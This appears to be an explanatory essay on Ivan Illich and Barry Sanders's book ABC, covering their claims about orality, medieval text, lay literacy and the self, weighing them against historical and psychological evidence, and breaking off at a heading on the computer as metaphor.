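# ABC: The Alphabetization of the Popular Mind, by Ivan Illich and Barry Sanders, on literacy and the computer as a model of the mind

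## What kind of book is ABC, and what did it take from the study of oral poetry?

*ABC: The Alphabetization of the Popular Mind* (1988) is a short cultural history by the social critic Ivan Illich and the medieval scholar Barry Sanders. It describes how alphabetic writing changed Western ideas of memory, language and the self, from Homer's Greece to the early years of the home computer. Illich and Sanders argue that several assumptions people now make about the mind arrived with writing, including the idea that memories are stored and retrieved. They end by worrying that people have begun to understand their speech and themselves on the model of the computer.

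### The authors and the making of the book

Illich (1926–2002) came from Vienna, studied theology in Rome and medieval history in Salzburg, and became a Catholic priest. In *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him*, the Canadian broadcaster David Cayley describes how Illich's attacks on American missionary work in Latin America brought him before an inquisition in Rome in 1968. Illich then left Church service and began to criticize the modern institutions he thought descended from the Church, such as schools and medicine. *Deschooling Society* and *Medical Nemesis* made him famous in the 1970s. Sanders taught English literature at Pitzer College in California.

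In August 1986, Illich gave a lecture to education researchers in San Francisco, *A Plea for Research on Lay Literacy*, explaining how a critic of schools came to write about Homer. The journal Interchange printed it in 1987, and a Spanish version, *Un alegato en favor de la investigación sobre el alfabetismo laico*, followed in 1989. By 1986 he thought *Deschooling Society* naive, because it attacked schools in the name of education and so assumed that human beings need education by nature. Historians of economics, Karl Polanyi above all, had persuaded him that "economic man" was a fairly recent creation. He began to suspect that the idea of a pupil who needs education had a history too, and looked for the conditions that made it possible to conceive of "educational needs". His search led him back to the Greek schools of the fifth and fourth centuries BC, and to the alphabet.

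According to Kirkus Reviews, *ABC* began with conversations between Illich and Sanders about medieval palaeography (the study of old handwriting) and the effect of the written word on twelfth-century society, and the subject then widened. When Cayley found Illich at a Toronto conference on orality and literacy in June 1987, the book was about to appear. North Point Press published it in the United States early the next year, and Marion Boyars published it in London. The book is short for its range, at 187 pages in the 1989 Vintage edition.

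The book has a preface, seven parts and a postscript. The first part, *Words and History*, opens with Homer. The second is about memory, and the third, *Text*, is about the spread of written records in the Middle Ages. In the fourth, *Translation and Language*, Illich and Sanders ask how Europeans came to think of languages as separate systems that only a translator can cross between. The fifth part is about the self, and the sixth is about storytelling, with Chaucer, Defoe and Mark Twain as its cases. In the last part, *From Taught Mother Tongue to Newspeak and Uniquack*, Illich and Sanders turn to the present and complain that scientific-sounding jargon is emptying ordinary speech of meaning. The postscript is titled "The Silence and the We".

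Reviewers admired the book's learning more than how it developed and concluded its argument. The Los Angeles Times, in *A B C The Alphabetization of the Popular Mind* (1988), called the book "dense and detailed". Kirkus Reviews noted that it deals mostly with the past and found it "curiously undeveloped for so massive a subject". Denis Foucambert, reviewing the French edition for Les Actes de Lecture in *ABC L'alphabétisation de l'esprit populaire* (1990), thought it ended oddly, with an undecided conclusion.

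### Singers and their phrases

The argument starts from the American classicist Milman Parry's discovery about Homer. In the late 1920s Parry wrote his doctoral work on the Homeric epithets, the descriptive tags that accompany names ("swift-footed Achilles"), and concluded that they belonged to a technique for composing aloud. Perovic (1998), in *Knowledge and Memory*, a philosophy thesis that draws on *ABC*, reports that Parry counted 29,000 repetitions of phrases of two or more words in some 27,000 lines of verse. The metre usually determined which epithet appeared, and meaning had little influence.

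A Homeric line has six metrical feet. When a singer must end a line with the name of a hero, he chooses what to call the hero based on how much of the line is left.

| Syllables left | Odysseus | Achilles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | *polutlas dios Odusseus* (much-enduring, godlike) | *podarkes dios Achilleus* (swift-footed, godlike) |
| 7 | *polumetis Odusseus* (of many counsels) | *podas okus Achilleus* (swift-footed) |
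| 5 | *dios Odusseus* (godlike) | *dios Achilleus* (godlike) |

Achilles is called "swift-footed" in the first book of the *Iliad* even while he sits idle beside his ships, because the singer has a phrase ready for each gap in the line and can use it without pausing. In the 1930s Parry and his student Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia who still composed long epics this way, accompanying themselves on a one-stringed fiddle. The same song came out differently each time they performed it.

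This is why Illich says that a bard does not search for the right word. The bard has to keep up with the beat of the lyre, and phrases from the traditional stock come to him in time with it. To weigh one word against another, he would have to stop and look at the line, but he has no written text to look at. Illich contrasts the bard with Virgil, his model of the literate poet, who was still correcting the *Aeneid* when he was dying.

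Illich goes further and says that an oral culture, a culture without writing, has no "words" in the dictionary's sense. A dictionary word has a fixed spelling and an entry that two people can check. In speech, Illich argues, pauses may set off a syllable or a whole sentence, but they do not mark off words, and every sound is gone before the speaker has finished making it. On this account, people learned to hear words as units only after they had seen them written down.

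The repetitions Parry found show that singers composed in phrases. They do not show that a singer could not pick out anything smaller, and the table suggests that he could, since the names Odysseus and Achilles both follow the same *dios*. It is safer to claim that no singer thought of a word as a fixed item that exists apart from anyone's saying it. Illich and Sanders, in a passage that Perovic quotes, also deny that oral cultures distinguish speaking from thinking. Homer provides some evidence against this, since in the ninth book of the *Iliad* Achilles says he hates the man who hides one thing in his heart and says another.

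The larger claims about thought came from two later scholars on whom Illich relies heavily. The classicist Eric Havelock argued that Greek science and literature, and the new ways of reasoning that came with them in the sixth and fifth centuries BC, can be understood only as part of a shift from an oral to a literate mentality. The Jesuit literary scholar Walter Ong, in *Orality and Literacy*, extended the contrast to oral cultures in general. As Perovic explains Ong's reasoning, where nobody can look anything up, a thought survives only if people can repeat it, so it has to take a memorable form, such as a proverb, a balanced pair or a stock scene. Speakers repeat themselves because listeners cannot turn back a page. Experiment is risky because a community may permanently lose whatever it stops reciting. Accounts of the past also gradually change to fit the present, because there is no written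 record to check them against.

All this is a plausible inference from the conditions of oral life, and it explains why oral verse and teaching take the forms they do. It is much harder to tell whether those conditions also determine what an individual in such a culture can think, and counting epithets cannot settle that question.

### From recomposing to storing

According to Kirkus Reviews, *ABC* says that oral tradition makes no distinction between recollecting and doing. If a song exists only in performance, remembering it means performing it. The book represents this kind of memory with Mnemosyne, the mother of the Muses. In the version of the myth that Perovic retells, the river Lethe washes the remains of past lives from the feet of the dead, and a poet blessed by the gods may drink them from Mnemosyne's spring. The poet receives these remains as something fluid and gives them a new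 shape. Les Actes de Lecture explains that Mnemosyne can know all that was, is and will be because each singer reinvents the past, including the order of events, to suit the present.

By the classical period, the idea of memory had changed. Foucambert's review traces the change through the book, starting with an image that it credits to Plato, in which remembering is a walk to the riverbank to pick up a piece of driftwood that only resembles one lost for ever. For the teacher of rhetoric, remembering is a trip to a storehouse to fetch the same object that was put there. The trained form of this memory is traditionally traced to the poet Simonides of Ceos. Cicero tells how Simonides left a banquet just before the roof fell in, and could name the crushed guests afterwards because he remembered where each had sat. Speakers turned this into a method. They imagined a building, put an image for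 each point of a speech in one of its rooms, and mentally walked through the rooms in order while they spoke.

Illich ties the change to the alphabet. Other scripts, he argues, give readers either an idea, for which they must find the word, or a row of consonants, which they must understand before they can pronounce it. The Greek alphabet, with its vowels, records the sound itself, so a person can read a line aloud correctly without understanding it. The contrast is too sharp, since most Chinese characters also contain a hint of their sound, but it explains why he thinks the alphabet first allowed the exact utterance of someone absent or dead to be heard again. He dates the effect on schooling to about 400 BC. Until then, he says, Athenian pupils learned *mousike*, the art of composing, and writing was a servile skill that mainly craftsmen practised. Only afterwards, in his account, could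 a teacher hand down the exact words of an earlier generation and comment on them in his own, which gave education a subject matter.

Plato saw this happen, and Illich reads the *Phaedrus* as his response. Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who refuses the gift of writing because people will become forgetful if they rely on marks outside themselves. A little later he compares the man who writes to someone sowing words that cannot defend themselves or teach anyone the truth. Illich thinks Plato understood better than most modern people that the change could not be reversed. Plato's own *Theaetetus* supports Illich's view. There Socrates likens memory to a writing material, a block of wax that takes impressions, and calls the wax a gift of Mnemosyne, who had earlier been the goddess of a flowing spring.

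The dates don't fit the story neatly. Simonides died around 468 BC, two generations before the date Illich gives for writing entering the schools, and the banquet story comes from a Roman who wrote four centuries later. If Simonides did devise the art of memory, the idea of memory as a storehouse came before schools taught writing. Illich could reply that Greeks had used the alphabet since the eighth century BC and that a way of thinking may spread before schools teach the skill behind it, though this reply depends on the most unusual part of his theory.

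### Literate minds that cannot read

In the 1986 lecture, Illich distinguishes two things that the English word "literacy" covers. Clerical literacy is the personal skill of reading and writing, which in medieval Europe belonged mostly to the clergy. Lay literacy is the set of assumptions about speech, memory and the self that everyone in a society built on written text comes to share, including those who cannot read. The term does not refer to illiterate people learning what books say by hearing them read.

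Illich says the lay literate is certain that speech can be frozen, memories can be stored and retrieved, secrets can be engraved in the conscience and examined there, and experience can be described. The Spanish translation negates each of these, making the lay literate certain that speech *cannot* be frozen. This must be a mistake, because Illich later writes of a past frozen in letters, and the only people he describes as lacking the idea of memory as a store are those in an oral culture.

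He calls the way of thinking that rests on these certainties the "literate mind." Its concepts make sense within a set of unstated assumptions, which he calls a "mental space," a term he takes from geometry. Euclid, as Illich tells it, stated his axioms as stipulations, but he took it as self-evident that parallel lines never meet. This presupposed a particular kind of space, though Euclid didn't know it. Scholars took that space to be a fact of nature for two thousand years, until Bernhard Riemann showed that it was a special case. Illich wants educators to see that concepts such as "memory" and "education" likewise look like facts about human beings but hold only inside a mental space that the alphabet created.

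Illich's history of geometry is loose. Euclid did list his assumption about parallels as a postulate, mathematicians worried about it from antiquity onwards, and Riemann gave his lecture in 1854, not at the start of the twentieth century, as Illich says. These corrections also affect his argument. Illich insists that no one can get back to the oral world by starting from literate certainties. But the mathematicians who developed non-Euclidean geometry were trained in Euclid's, and they developed it by examining his rules. Parry, a literate scholar who counted phrases in a printed Homer, seems to be a similar case.

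A mental space is hard to see from within, so Illich looks for it through what he calls a root metaphor, the object an age uses to picture the self and its place in the world. For the literate mind, this was the book. In his later study of twelfth-century reading, *In the Vineyard of the Text*, he wrote that the book "has now ceased to be the root-metaphor of the age" (quoted on the blog *New Scare City*, 2009). He thought the computer was taking its place.

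Unlike most researchers on literacy, Illich claims that the literate mind spreads without the skill of reading. The usual view was that people acquire it by learning to read, and the best-known support for this came from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who worked among Central Asian villagers in the early 1930s. Luria told them that all bears in the far north are white, named a place in the far north, and asked what colour the bears there were. Villagers who could not read tended to answer that they had never been there and could not say. Those with a little schooling concluded that the bears were white. Illich accepts that people who learn to read begin to reason from statements as well as from experience, but he rejects as wholly false the inference that an individual's new mentality comes from the individual's new skill. He says that since the Middle Ages the certainties of the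 literate mind have reached most people through the law and the Church rather than through reading, and that a campaign to teach "written communication" might even undermine them.

*ABC* rests on the same idea. According to Les Actes de Lecture, Illich and Sanders use "alphabetization" to mean the making of an alphabetic way of thinking, not learning one's letters. This idea also makes the theory hard to test. If readers and non-readers in a literate society share one mind, comparing them will reveal nothing about it. Luria's results are then puzzling, because his villagers lived in a region that had known written scripture and written law for a thousand years, and by Illich's reasoning this should have had some effect on how they thought. Illich might answer that Arabic script usually leaves out the short vowels and so is not an alphabet in his sense, but then his explanation depends heavily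 on a few missing letters. The better test is to study a society before and after written text became established there. Illich and Sanders chose western Europe in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

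## How does the book say medieval text changed the self, and does the evidence support it?

Illich uses "text" to mean past speech that is fixed on a page for the eye to take in and thought of as separate from any one copy. Two people with different editions of *Emma*, for example, will agree that they have read the same novel. Illich argues that Europeans could not think of writing this way until about 1150, and that once they could, they began to picture the self as a text too.

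### A page for the eye

According to Illich, early medieval scribes ran their letters together in unbroken lines of thirty to fifty, and a reader found the words by saying the line aloud and listening. Scribes also copied by ear. Either one monk dictated to several scribes, or a scribe working alone read aloud as many words as he could remember and then wrote to his own dictation. Around the time of Bede, who was born in the 670s, teachers began to put spaces between words to help slow novices learn Latin vocabulary. As a side effect, scribes could copy by eye, one word at a time. *The Air Is an Immense Library. Another Pedagogy of Ivan Illich* (García, 2023) quotes Illich's later study of medieval reading, in which copyists grasp words "as if they were ideograms" and the monks' noisy writing rooms fall silent.

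Illich says the text emerged only after the generation of Bernard of Clairvaux and Peter Abelard, when scribes combined spaces between words with a number of other small techniques. They gave chapters titles and numbers, marked quotations in another colour and put summaries in the margins. (Illich adds numbered verses, but the verse numbers in modern Bibles come from sixteenth-century printers.) Tables of contents and alphabetical subject indexes followed, which let readers turn to the passage they wanted instead of going through a book from beginning to end. Monasteries also changed how they stored books. Early in the twelfth century they kept them in the treasury with the jewels and relics, and an abbot would bring them out so that each monk could choose one for the coming months. By the end of the century monasteries had put titles on the books, moved them to shelves in a separate library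 and started to make catalogues.

Les Actes de Lecture reports that *ABC* illustrates the change by contrasting Bernard with Thomas Aquinas. Bernard quoted from memory and dictated without going back over what he had said. In the next century, Aquinas planned his works in outline, and students followed the structure of an argument with the text on their knees. The contrast is a little too neat, since Aquinas's secretaries remembered him dictating to several of them at once. Still, a work like his *Summa*, divided into numbered questions, objections and replies, is far easier to follow on a page than by ear.

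The index matters most for the idea of a text. As Perovic explains, drawing on Illich, the alphabet is a trivial sequence that has nothing to do with the order of a story. A monk followed the order of the book, whereas someone who uses an index looks up a subject he already has in mind. He can also cite a passage by its place and expect others to find it there in their own copies. Illich concludes that many of the social effects historians attribute to printing came from these changes, three centuries before Gutenberg. He also suggests that heretical and obscene books multiplied partly because neighbours could no longer hear what a person was reading.

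### Did the ancients read silently?

Illich says that silent reading cannot have been normal before the seventh century, because the lines had no word breaks. In the 1986 lecture, he says Augustine discovered that he could read without making a sound or waking his brothers. But in the sixth book of the *Confessions*, Augustine describes Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, reading silently, and wonders whether he does it to avoid questions from listeners or to spare his voice. In the eighth book, Augustine himself silently reads a passage from Paul's letters in a garden, and he does not treat this as remarkable. Illich had the Ambrose story right by 1993, when, as García quotes him, he described Augustine as puzzled by Ambrose's reading.

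The classicist Bernard Knox, in *Silent Reading in Antiquity* (1968), found older evidence of silent reading in Athenian plays. In Euripides' *Hippolytus*, Theseus reads a tablet left by his dead wife and cries out before anyone else knows what is written on it. In Aristophanes' *Knights*, a slave reads an oracle to himself while calling for wine, and his companion has to ask what he has read. A. K. Gavrilov, in *Techniques of Reading in Classical Antiquity* (1997), added that nobody can read aloud fluently unless the eye runs ahead of the voice. He thought Augustine was surprised mainly that Ambrose read silently in front of visitors. In *Space Between Words*, published the same year, Paul Saenger defended a milder form of the older view. He argued that text without spaces between words was laborious to read, and that fast silent reading became common only as word spacing spread from Ireland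 to the Continent, where it was well established by the eleventh century.

Knox and Gavrilov are right that ancient readers could read silently, as Thai readers do every day in a script without spaces between words. Saenger's claim about speed and habit is harder to refute, and it is enough for Illich, whose argument depends on readers routinely searching pages. But this makes the spaces less important to his argument, and the indexes and chapter headings more important.

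### From clods of earth to charters

Very few people in the twelfth century ever used an index, so Illich has to explain how the text reached everyone else, and his first answer is the law. In an oral society, he says, a man backs his word with an oath, a curse he calls down on himself if he breaks it. A father put a clod of earth into the hand of the son who would inherit his land, and a seller walked the land with the buyer. Over the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, documents replaced these customs. A notary described the boundary, for example as a straight line from a dog-shaped rock to a stream, and whoever held the description owned the land. Even people who could not read learned that owning land now meant holding a document.

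Anglo-Saxon charters already often traced the edge of an estate from landmark to landmark, but later many more people's property depended on such documents. Illich relies here on the historian M. T. Clanchy, whose book he recommends to his audience. Illich says that the documents used to transfer estates multiplied a hundredfold or more between the early twelfth century and the late thirteenth. Clanchy's figures, in extracts from his introduction that michaelgheller reproduces in *From Memory to Written Record, England 1066-1307, by M.T. Clanchy*, support a great increase but do not establish its size. About 2,000 charters and writs survive from Anglo-Saxon England, and tens of thousands from the thirteenth century. Clanchy estimates that scribes may have written eight million charters for smallholders and serfs in the thirteenth century alone, but he calls any count of lost documents conjecture.

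Sealing wax gives a better idea of how fast the production of documents grew, because the accounts of its use do not depend on which parchments survived. The University of Oregon's *The Emergence of "Extensive Rule in England* reproduces Clanchy's figures for the Chancery, the office that wrote the king's letters. The Chancery used about three and a half pounds of wax a week in the 1220s and more than thirty by the 1260s, nearly a ninefold increase in forty years. These figures cover royal letters, not deeds between neighbours.

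The papal figures in the *Les Actes de Lecture* review of *ABC* need more caution. The review gives 280 surviving documents from the reign of Innocent III (1198–1216) and more than 50,000 from that of "Boniface IV" a century later. Boniface IV was pope from 608 to 615, according to the *History of the Christian Church*, so the review probably means Boniface VIII, who reigned from 1294 to 1303. It also seems to compare a yearly average with a total. Papal letters averaged about 280 a year around 1200 and 3,646 a year early in the fourteenth century, a thirteenfold rise rather than the nearly two hundredfold rise implied by the review's figures.

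Clanchy's evidence strongly supports Illich on how far down society documents reached. By the reign of Edward I (1272–1307), serfs were using charters to transfer property to one another, and a statute required them to own seals. Two centuries earlier, only the king is known to have had a seal. In the extracts that michaelgheller reproduces, Clanchy says that people who used writing took part in literacy even if they lacked a clerk's skills, which is close to what Illich means by lay literacy.

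But people kept using the older signs alongside documents. Clanchy's *Tenacious Letters* describes a broken knife, still kept at Durham cathedral, that Stephen de Bulmer gave in the mid-twelfth century to mark the gift of a chapel. A smaller parchment label on the handle records the details. In a dispute at Canterbury in 1102, one side argued that the spoken word of three bishops outweighed letters from the pope, which were only "sheepskins blackened with ink" with a lump of lead attached. As late as the 1290s, when Edward's lawyers demanded written proof of the great landowners' privileges, so few could supply it that the crown had to accept long possession instead.

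Clanchy also disagrees with Illich about what writing does to the mind. "It is language itself which forms mentalities, not literacy", he writes, and he warns that little can be known about the mental experience of medieval peasants. Charters prove that serfs used documents, but not that they thought of themselves as something like a document. Illich turns to the Church for evidence of that.

### The written conscience

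Late Romanesque sculptors carved a devil who sits on his coiled tail and writes down everything people do, say and think. Over the main door of the parish church, they showed Christ as judge, with an angel holding the Book of Life open at one soul's page. Illich says every peasant and kitchen maid who went in learned that their deeds were written in heaven. God would consult a record of things the community had mercifully forgotten.

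In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council required every Christian to confess at least once a year. Illich calls this the first Church law to state explicitly that an obligation applied to all Christians, men and women alike. In his account, people had been saying their prayers in local versions for a thousand years, some so garbled that they made no sense. Now penitents had to recite the Our Father and the Creed word for word, as if checking a copy against its original, before the priest turned to the wrongs recorded in their conscience. *ABC* likewise describes conscience, in a passage quoted by Les Actes de Lecture, as a register of a person's actions which others can read and examine, whether or not they are literate.

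Illich sees the same model in the courts. Where no document existed, a judge could try to read the accused's soul, using torture to force it open. The accused learned to accept that the statement read out to him matched one engraved in his heart. A simpler explanation is that courts needed another kind of proof after the council of 1215 also forbade priests to bless trials by ordeal, in which God was supposed to reveal guilt through fire or water. England had the flood of documents that Clanchy describes, but its common-law courts turned to juries and never made torture part of their ordinary procedure.

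The religious images are also older than the visible text, and they do not depend on the alphabet. In the Book of Daniel, the heavenly court opens its books in a passage written in Aramaic, whose script left out most vowels. Egyptian painters showed the god Thoth recording the weighing of a dead person's heart centuries before the Greek alphabet existed. Private confession was also well established by 1215. Irish monks had spread it from the sixth century onwards, with written lists of sins and the penance due for each. Illich could reply that what was new was how many people met these ideas and when they became compulsory. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the Church's organization at least as important as the visible text.

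In *The Self*, a part of *ABC*, Illich and Sanders (1988) say that every language has a first person singular, such as the Hebrew *ani*, which points back at the speaker. But they argue that people in most ages had an "I" without having a self. They define a self as someone who owns a stored past and watches over it. Such a self, they argue, could not exist without the alphabet, which made it possible to think of memory as a storehouse. They call the self an "alphabetic construct" and say that it took shape slowly.

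Huckleberry Finn is an example of what they mean. As Les Actes de Lecture explains their reading, Twain spells Huck's speech the way it sounds, so although Huck is a talkative narrator, a reader has to study the page in silence to catch every nuance. Writing is also central to the novel's moral crisis. Huck's conscience tells him that he is sinning by helping Jim, an enslaved man, to escape. He writes to Jim's owner and feels washed clean. Then he remembers Jim on the river, singing and standing Huck's watch so that Huck could sleep, and he tears up the letter. The scene illustrates what it would mean to keep a conscience on paper, but a novel from the 1880s is not evidence of how a thirteenth-century villager experienced his own conscience.

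### Readers and non-readers compared

Psychologists have tried to find out what literacy does by comparing living people. Luria, who gave villagers in Central Asia the puzzle about white bears, also showed them a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which did not belong. Of the 26 villagers who could not read, 21 grouped the objects by practical use, typically keeping the log because the tools were useless without it. All twelve young people with a year or two of schooling grouped the objects by category and said the log did not belong.

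Luria also asked villagers to describe their own characters. One man said he could not speak about his own heart and told Luria to ask other people. His answer seems to show the missing self that Illich and Sanders describe, but Luria's study cannot separate the effect of reading from the effects of school and politics. Luria was working during the collectivization of agriculture, and the people who had learned to read had also joined collective farms, where they planned work together and criticized themselves and one another at meetings.

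In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, who had invented their own script in the nineteenth century. The Vai taught it to one another at home and used it mostly for letters and personal records. Others learned Arabic script in Qur'anic schools or English in government schools, and many could not read at all. Scribner and Cole gave all these groups tests of memory, classification and logic. People who had attended the English-language schools were better at explaining their answers. Those who knew only the Vai script showed no general advantage over non-readers, but they did better at tasks close to what they used the script for. One was explaining a board game to someone who could not see it, which resembles writing a letter. Qur'anic students did better at memorizing a list that grew by one word at each attempt, much as they learned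 scripture.

The Vai script is a syllabary, with a sign for each syllable, but by Illich's own standard that is a weak reason to dismiss the study. He singles out the alphabet because a reader can pronounce it without understanding it, and the Vai signs also record vowels and can be sounded out. A better objection is that the Vai wrote without spaces between words and had no indexes or catalogues. Their letters therefore resembled pages from before Bede rather than the pages after Abelard that Illich thinks changed the self.

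There is good evidence that learning an alphabet in particular changes how people hear speech. In Portugal, José Morais and his colleagues (1979) asked adults to remove the first sound from a spoken word, and those who had never learned to read could rarely do it. Charles Read and his colleagues (1986) found the same difficulty among Chinese adults who could read characters but had never learned an alphabetic spelling. Brain imaging provides similar evidence. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil, including some who had learned to read only as adults. Readers' brains responded more strongly to written words in one region of the left visual cortex, and to spoken language in an area that processes its sounds.

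Alexis Hervais-Adelman and his colleagues (2022) looked for the second effect among 91 Hindi speakers in India, 22 of whom could not read at first and took six months of lessons. Hindi is written in Devanagari, a script whose basic signs each stand for a consonant and a vowel. Learning it strengthened connections between brain areas that handle speech sounds and those involved in handwriting, but the researchers found no change in the brain's response to speech. The difference may come from the script or from the design of the two studies.

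These results support Illich's claim less than they seem to, because the effects appear in people who have personally learned to read. Portuguese villagers had lived with the Church's confession and the king's written law for centuries, yet those who could not read still did not hear speech as a row of separate sounds. This change, at least, comes from the individual's ability to read, a connection Illich rejects. Also, no scan measures whether someone thinks of conscience as a record.

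### Testing a shared mentality

Illich can still answer that comparing individuals misses a mentality their whole society shares. Scribner and Cole support half of his position, because they found that learning a script does not by itself give a person a new way of reasoning. But failing to find an effect in individuals is not evidence of an effect in the whole society.

His theory makes a testable prediction. People who cannot read, but who live under written law and regular confession, should talk about memory and conscience much as their literate neighbours do, and differently from non-readers in places where documents play little part. A historian might be able to test this for medieval Europe using court testimony, if enough survives from before and after charters reached a region. However, clerks wrote the testimony down and may have put it into their own terms.

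China had a large written bureaucracy but no alphabet, so it helps separate the effects of the alphabet from those of record-keeping. A Daoist text of 1171 tells believers to record their good and bad deeds each day, give them points and add up the balance. Such books, known as ledgers of merit and demerit, became very popular in later centuries. The 1171 text treats conscience as a written account in the same century to which Illich dates the European text, and in a script that he thinks gives the reader ideas instead of sounds. Record-keeping is therefore the more likely common cause, and Clanchy also looks there for the origins of lay literacy in England.

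## Why did Illich and Sanders fear the computer as a model of the mind?

In the last part of *ABC*, Illich and Sanders turn from medieval pages to what states and sciences later did to ordinary speech. They start with a Spanish grammar of 1492 and finish with Orwell and the computer. Illich explained the fear behind these chapters more fully in lectures between 1984 and 1987.

### A grammar for the queen

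Illich grew up among several languages and said he had no first language. In CBC's *Part Moon Part Travelling Salesman* (1989), a series of radio conversations with Cayley, he says that most people in history learned to speak without learning "a language". They spoke one way to a peasant and another to a shoemaker. Illich and Sanders make a similar point about the Javanese. According to *Les Actes de Lecture*, a Javanese speaker answers an unfamiliar sentence with "I did not understand you" rather than "I do not speak your language".

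Illich traces the modern idea of a language to Antonio de Nebrija, who offered Queen Isabella of Castile the first printed grammar of a modern European tongue. In Illich's account, the queen saw no point in it, since her subjects already had perfect command of their own speech. Nebrija answered that she was founding a state that would govern through officials, and that it needed one language in which to address everybody. He would make that language from the best of what Spaniards already said, then teach it back to them in its correct form. This is the "taught mother tongue" of the chapter's title. Nebrija also worried about what people read, because printers were producing more books than the authorities could confiscate. Les Actes de Lecture says he hoped compulsory lessons in a standard language would keep people away from doubtful books.

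Nebrija's prologue differs a little from this account. When the queen asks what use the book could be, the bishop of Ávila answers before Nebrija can, saying that the peoples she conquers will need her laws and, with them, her language. Nebrija finished printing the grammar two weeks after Columbus sailed, and the foreigners he names as likely learners are Basques, Navarrese, French and Italians. Nobody reprinted it until the eighteenth century, and many missionaries in Mexico and Peru learned the local languages instead of teaching Castilian. Nebrija's example shows that a scholar in 1492 could think of language as an instrument of government, but not that governments soon used it as one.

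### Newspeak and uniquack

Illich took the argument further in a lecture at Queen's University in Canada on 29 February 1984, in a series about Orwell. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the ruling Party is replacing English with Newspeak, whose vocabulary shrinks every year until nobody can put a disloyal thought into words. According to the university's summary, Illich thought Orwell was caricaturing what happens when speakers treat ordinary language as if they could reduce it to a code.

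In a code, sender and receiver share a table that pairs each signal with a meaning, and the meaning is the same whoever sends it. But in conversation, "It's cold in here" may be a complaint, an apology or a request to shut the window, depending on who says it to whom. Orwell's models for Newspeak included Basic English, a vocabulary of 850 words that C. K. Ogden published in 1930 for international use. Les Actes de Lecture says Basic English came from computer language, but there were no computer languages in 1930.

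"Uniquack" is Illich's name for the spread of scientific-sounding words that no longer mean anything definite. The name is probably a pun on UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, and "duckspeak", Orwell's word for talk as mindless as quacking. Illich and Sanders call such words "amoeba words" because they have no fixed shape. Their example is "energy". In physics, energy has a definition and a unit, the joule, which is the energy it takes to push with a force of one newton over a distance of one metre. The total energy in a closed system never changes. When politicians speak of an "energy crisis", the shortage is usually of oil. Illich thought the word had returned to everyday speech from science with great authority but almost no meaning.

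The example is weaker than it looks, because "energy" meant vigour in English long before physicists borrowed it in the nineteenth century. A minister who asks people to save energy is asking them to burn less fuel, which a meter can measure. Illich's complaint is fairer when people use the word to lend scientific authority to something nobody could measure, as when a healer offers to rebalance a patient's energy. Illich and Sanders say, in a line the Los Angeles Times quotes, that "terminological waste merely generates noise in everyday conversation", and they compare it to the cement that economic growth has spread over the land.

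Illich insisted that uniquack is a feature of language, while Newspeak is an attitude to it. Anyone with a transcript could look for uniquack by marking the words the speakers can't define, but the transcript might not reveal Newspeak. A doctor could give a patient bad news in plain English, without any uniquack, and still think of the task as transmitting a message. Two friends could use a uniquack term like "energy levels" to complain about how they feel and mean every word. Orwell's Newspeak is in one way the opposite of uniquack, because the Party gives each word a single rigid meaning, whereas nobody has settled what uniquack words mean. But neither requires a speaker to mean anything in particular.

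### Winston's re-education

Illich gives his longest reading of Orwell in the 1986 lecture on lay literacy. He says that when Orwell was writing, the vocabulary of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) was not yet used outside the laboratory. Illich looked up the new sense of "communication" in the supplement to the Oxford English Dictionary, and the first example he found was a 1945 advertisement in which Western Union sought carriers of communications, meaning messengers. He thinks Orwell sensed a way of thinking that had no name yet and wrote a parable about it.

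Winston Smith, the hero of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, rewrites old newspapers for the Ministry of Truth. Illich regards this as an extreme abuse of language, but still a literate one, since a forger needs the idea of a true record. After the Thought Police arrest Winston, O'Brien tortures him and asks why the Party clings to power. When Winston suggests that it rules people for their own good, O'Brien increases the pain. He says that the Party wants power for its own sake, and that power means tearing minds to pieces and putting them together in new shapes. In Illich's reading, Winston must stop looking for a "why" and for a person behind the words. When O'Brien holds up four fingers and gives a different number, Winston has to accept the message and disregard the speaker.

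Pain cannot complete the lesson, because it does not destroy what Illich, following Orwell, calls Winston's decency. Winston loses that in Room 101, where O'Brien threatens him with rats and Winston begs him to set them on Julia, the woman he loves, instead. When Winston and Julia meet again, each admits to having betrayed the other and meant it. In Illich's reading, Winston has now given up his self and can take his place in a state that has become a computer. Illich calls Orwell an optimist for supposing that this would take torture. Illich thought people in the 1980s were coming to see themselves as parts of such a system without being tortured.

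Parts of the novel support this reading. In the appendix on Newspeak, Orwell says the Party hopes people will eventually speak from the larynx without using the higher parts of the brain. But Illich takes O'Brien's phrase "collective solipsism" as Orwell's name for machines exchanging messages, whereas in the novel it refers to the Party's doctrine that reality exists only in its own collective mind. O'Brien is also a strange representative of a world without persons, since he has watched Winston for seven years and knows what frightens him most. However well the parable fits, a novel published in 1949 is not evidence that people's minds had changed by 1986.

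### Silence and "we"

In the postscript, Illich and Sanders say they think the silence literate people know is itself a product of the alphabet. It is both the quiet of someone reading alone and the gap between written words. In digital signalling, that gap becomes a zero, the "no" that separates one beep from the next. They read the number of Room 101 in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the binary sequence one-zero-one, though the usual explanation is that Orwell took it from a conference room at the BBC. They say this sequence is what now connects Winston and Julia, who can no longer say "we" after their betrayal.

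The rest of the postscript is mostly about the pronoun "we". "I" always means the person speaking, but "we" can mean many things, and some languages have separate words for them. In the pidgin of New Guinea, *mipela* means "I and my companions, but not you", and *yumi* means "you and I". Old English had a special form for "we two". Modern English has only one "we", which doesn't show who is included or whether the listener has any choice. Illich and Sanders call this the "we" of propaganda, and say that missionaries and salesmen use it to enlist people who never agreed to join. They admit that they used it throughout the book and that it silenced them, since readers could learn nothing from it about the two men writing.

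Illich and Sanders are right about what "we" can hide, but neither writing nor computers can have caused English to lack separate words for a "we" that includes the listener and one that doesn't. Homer's Greek did not make this distinction, and neither did the other early Indo-European languages.

### The computer as metaphor

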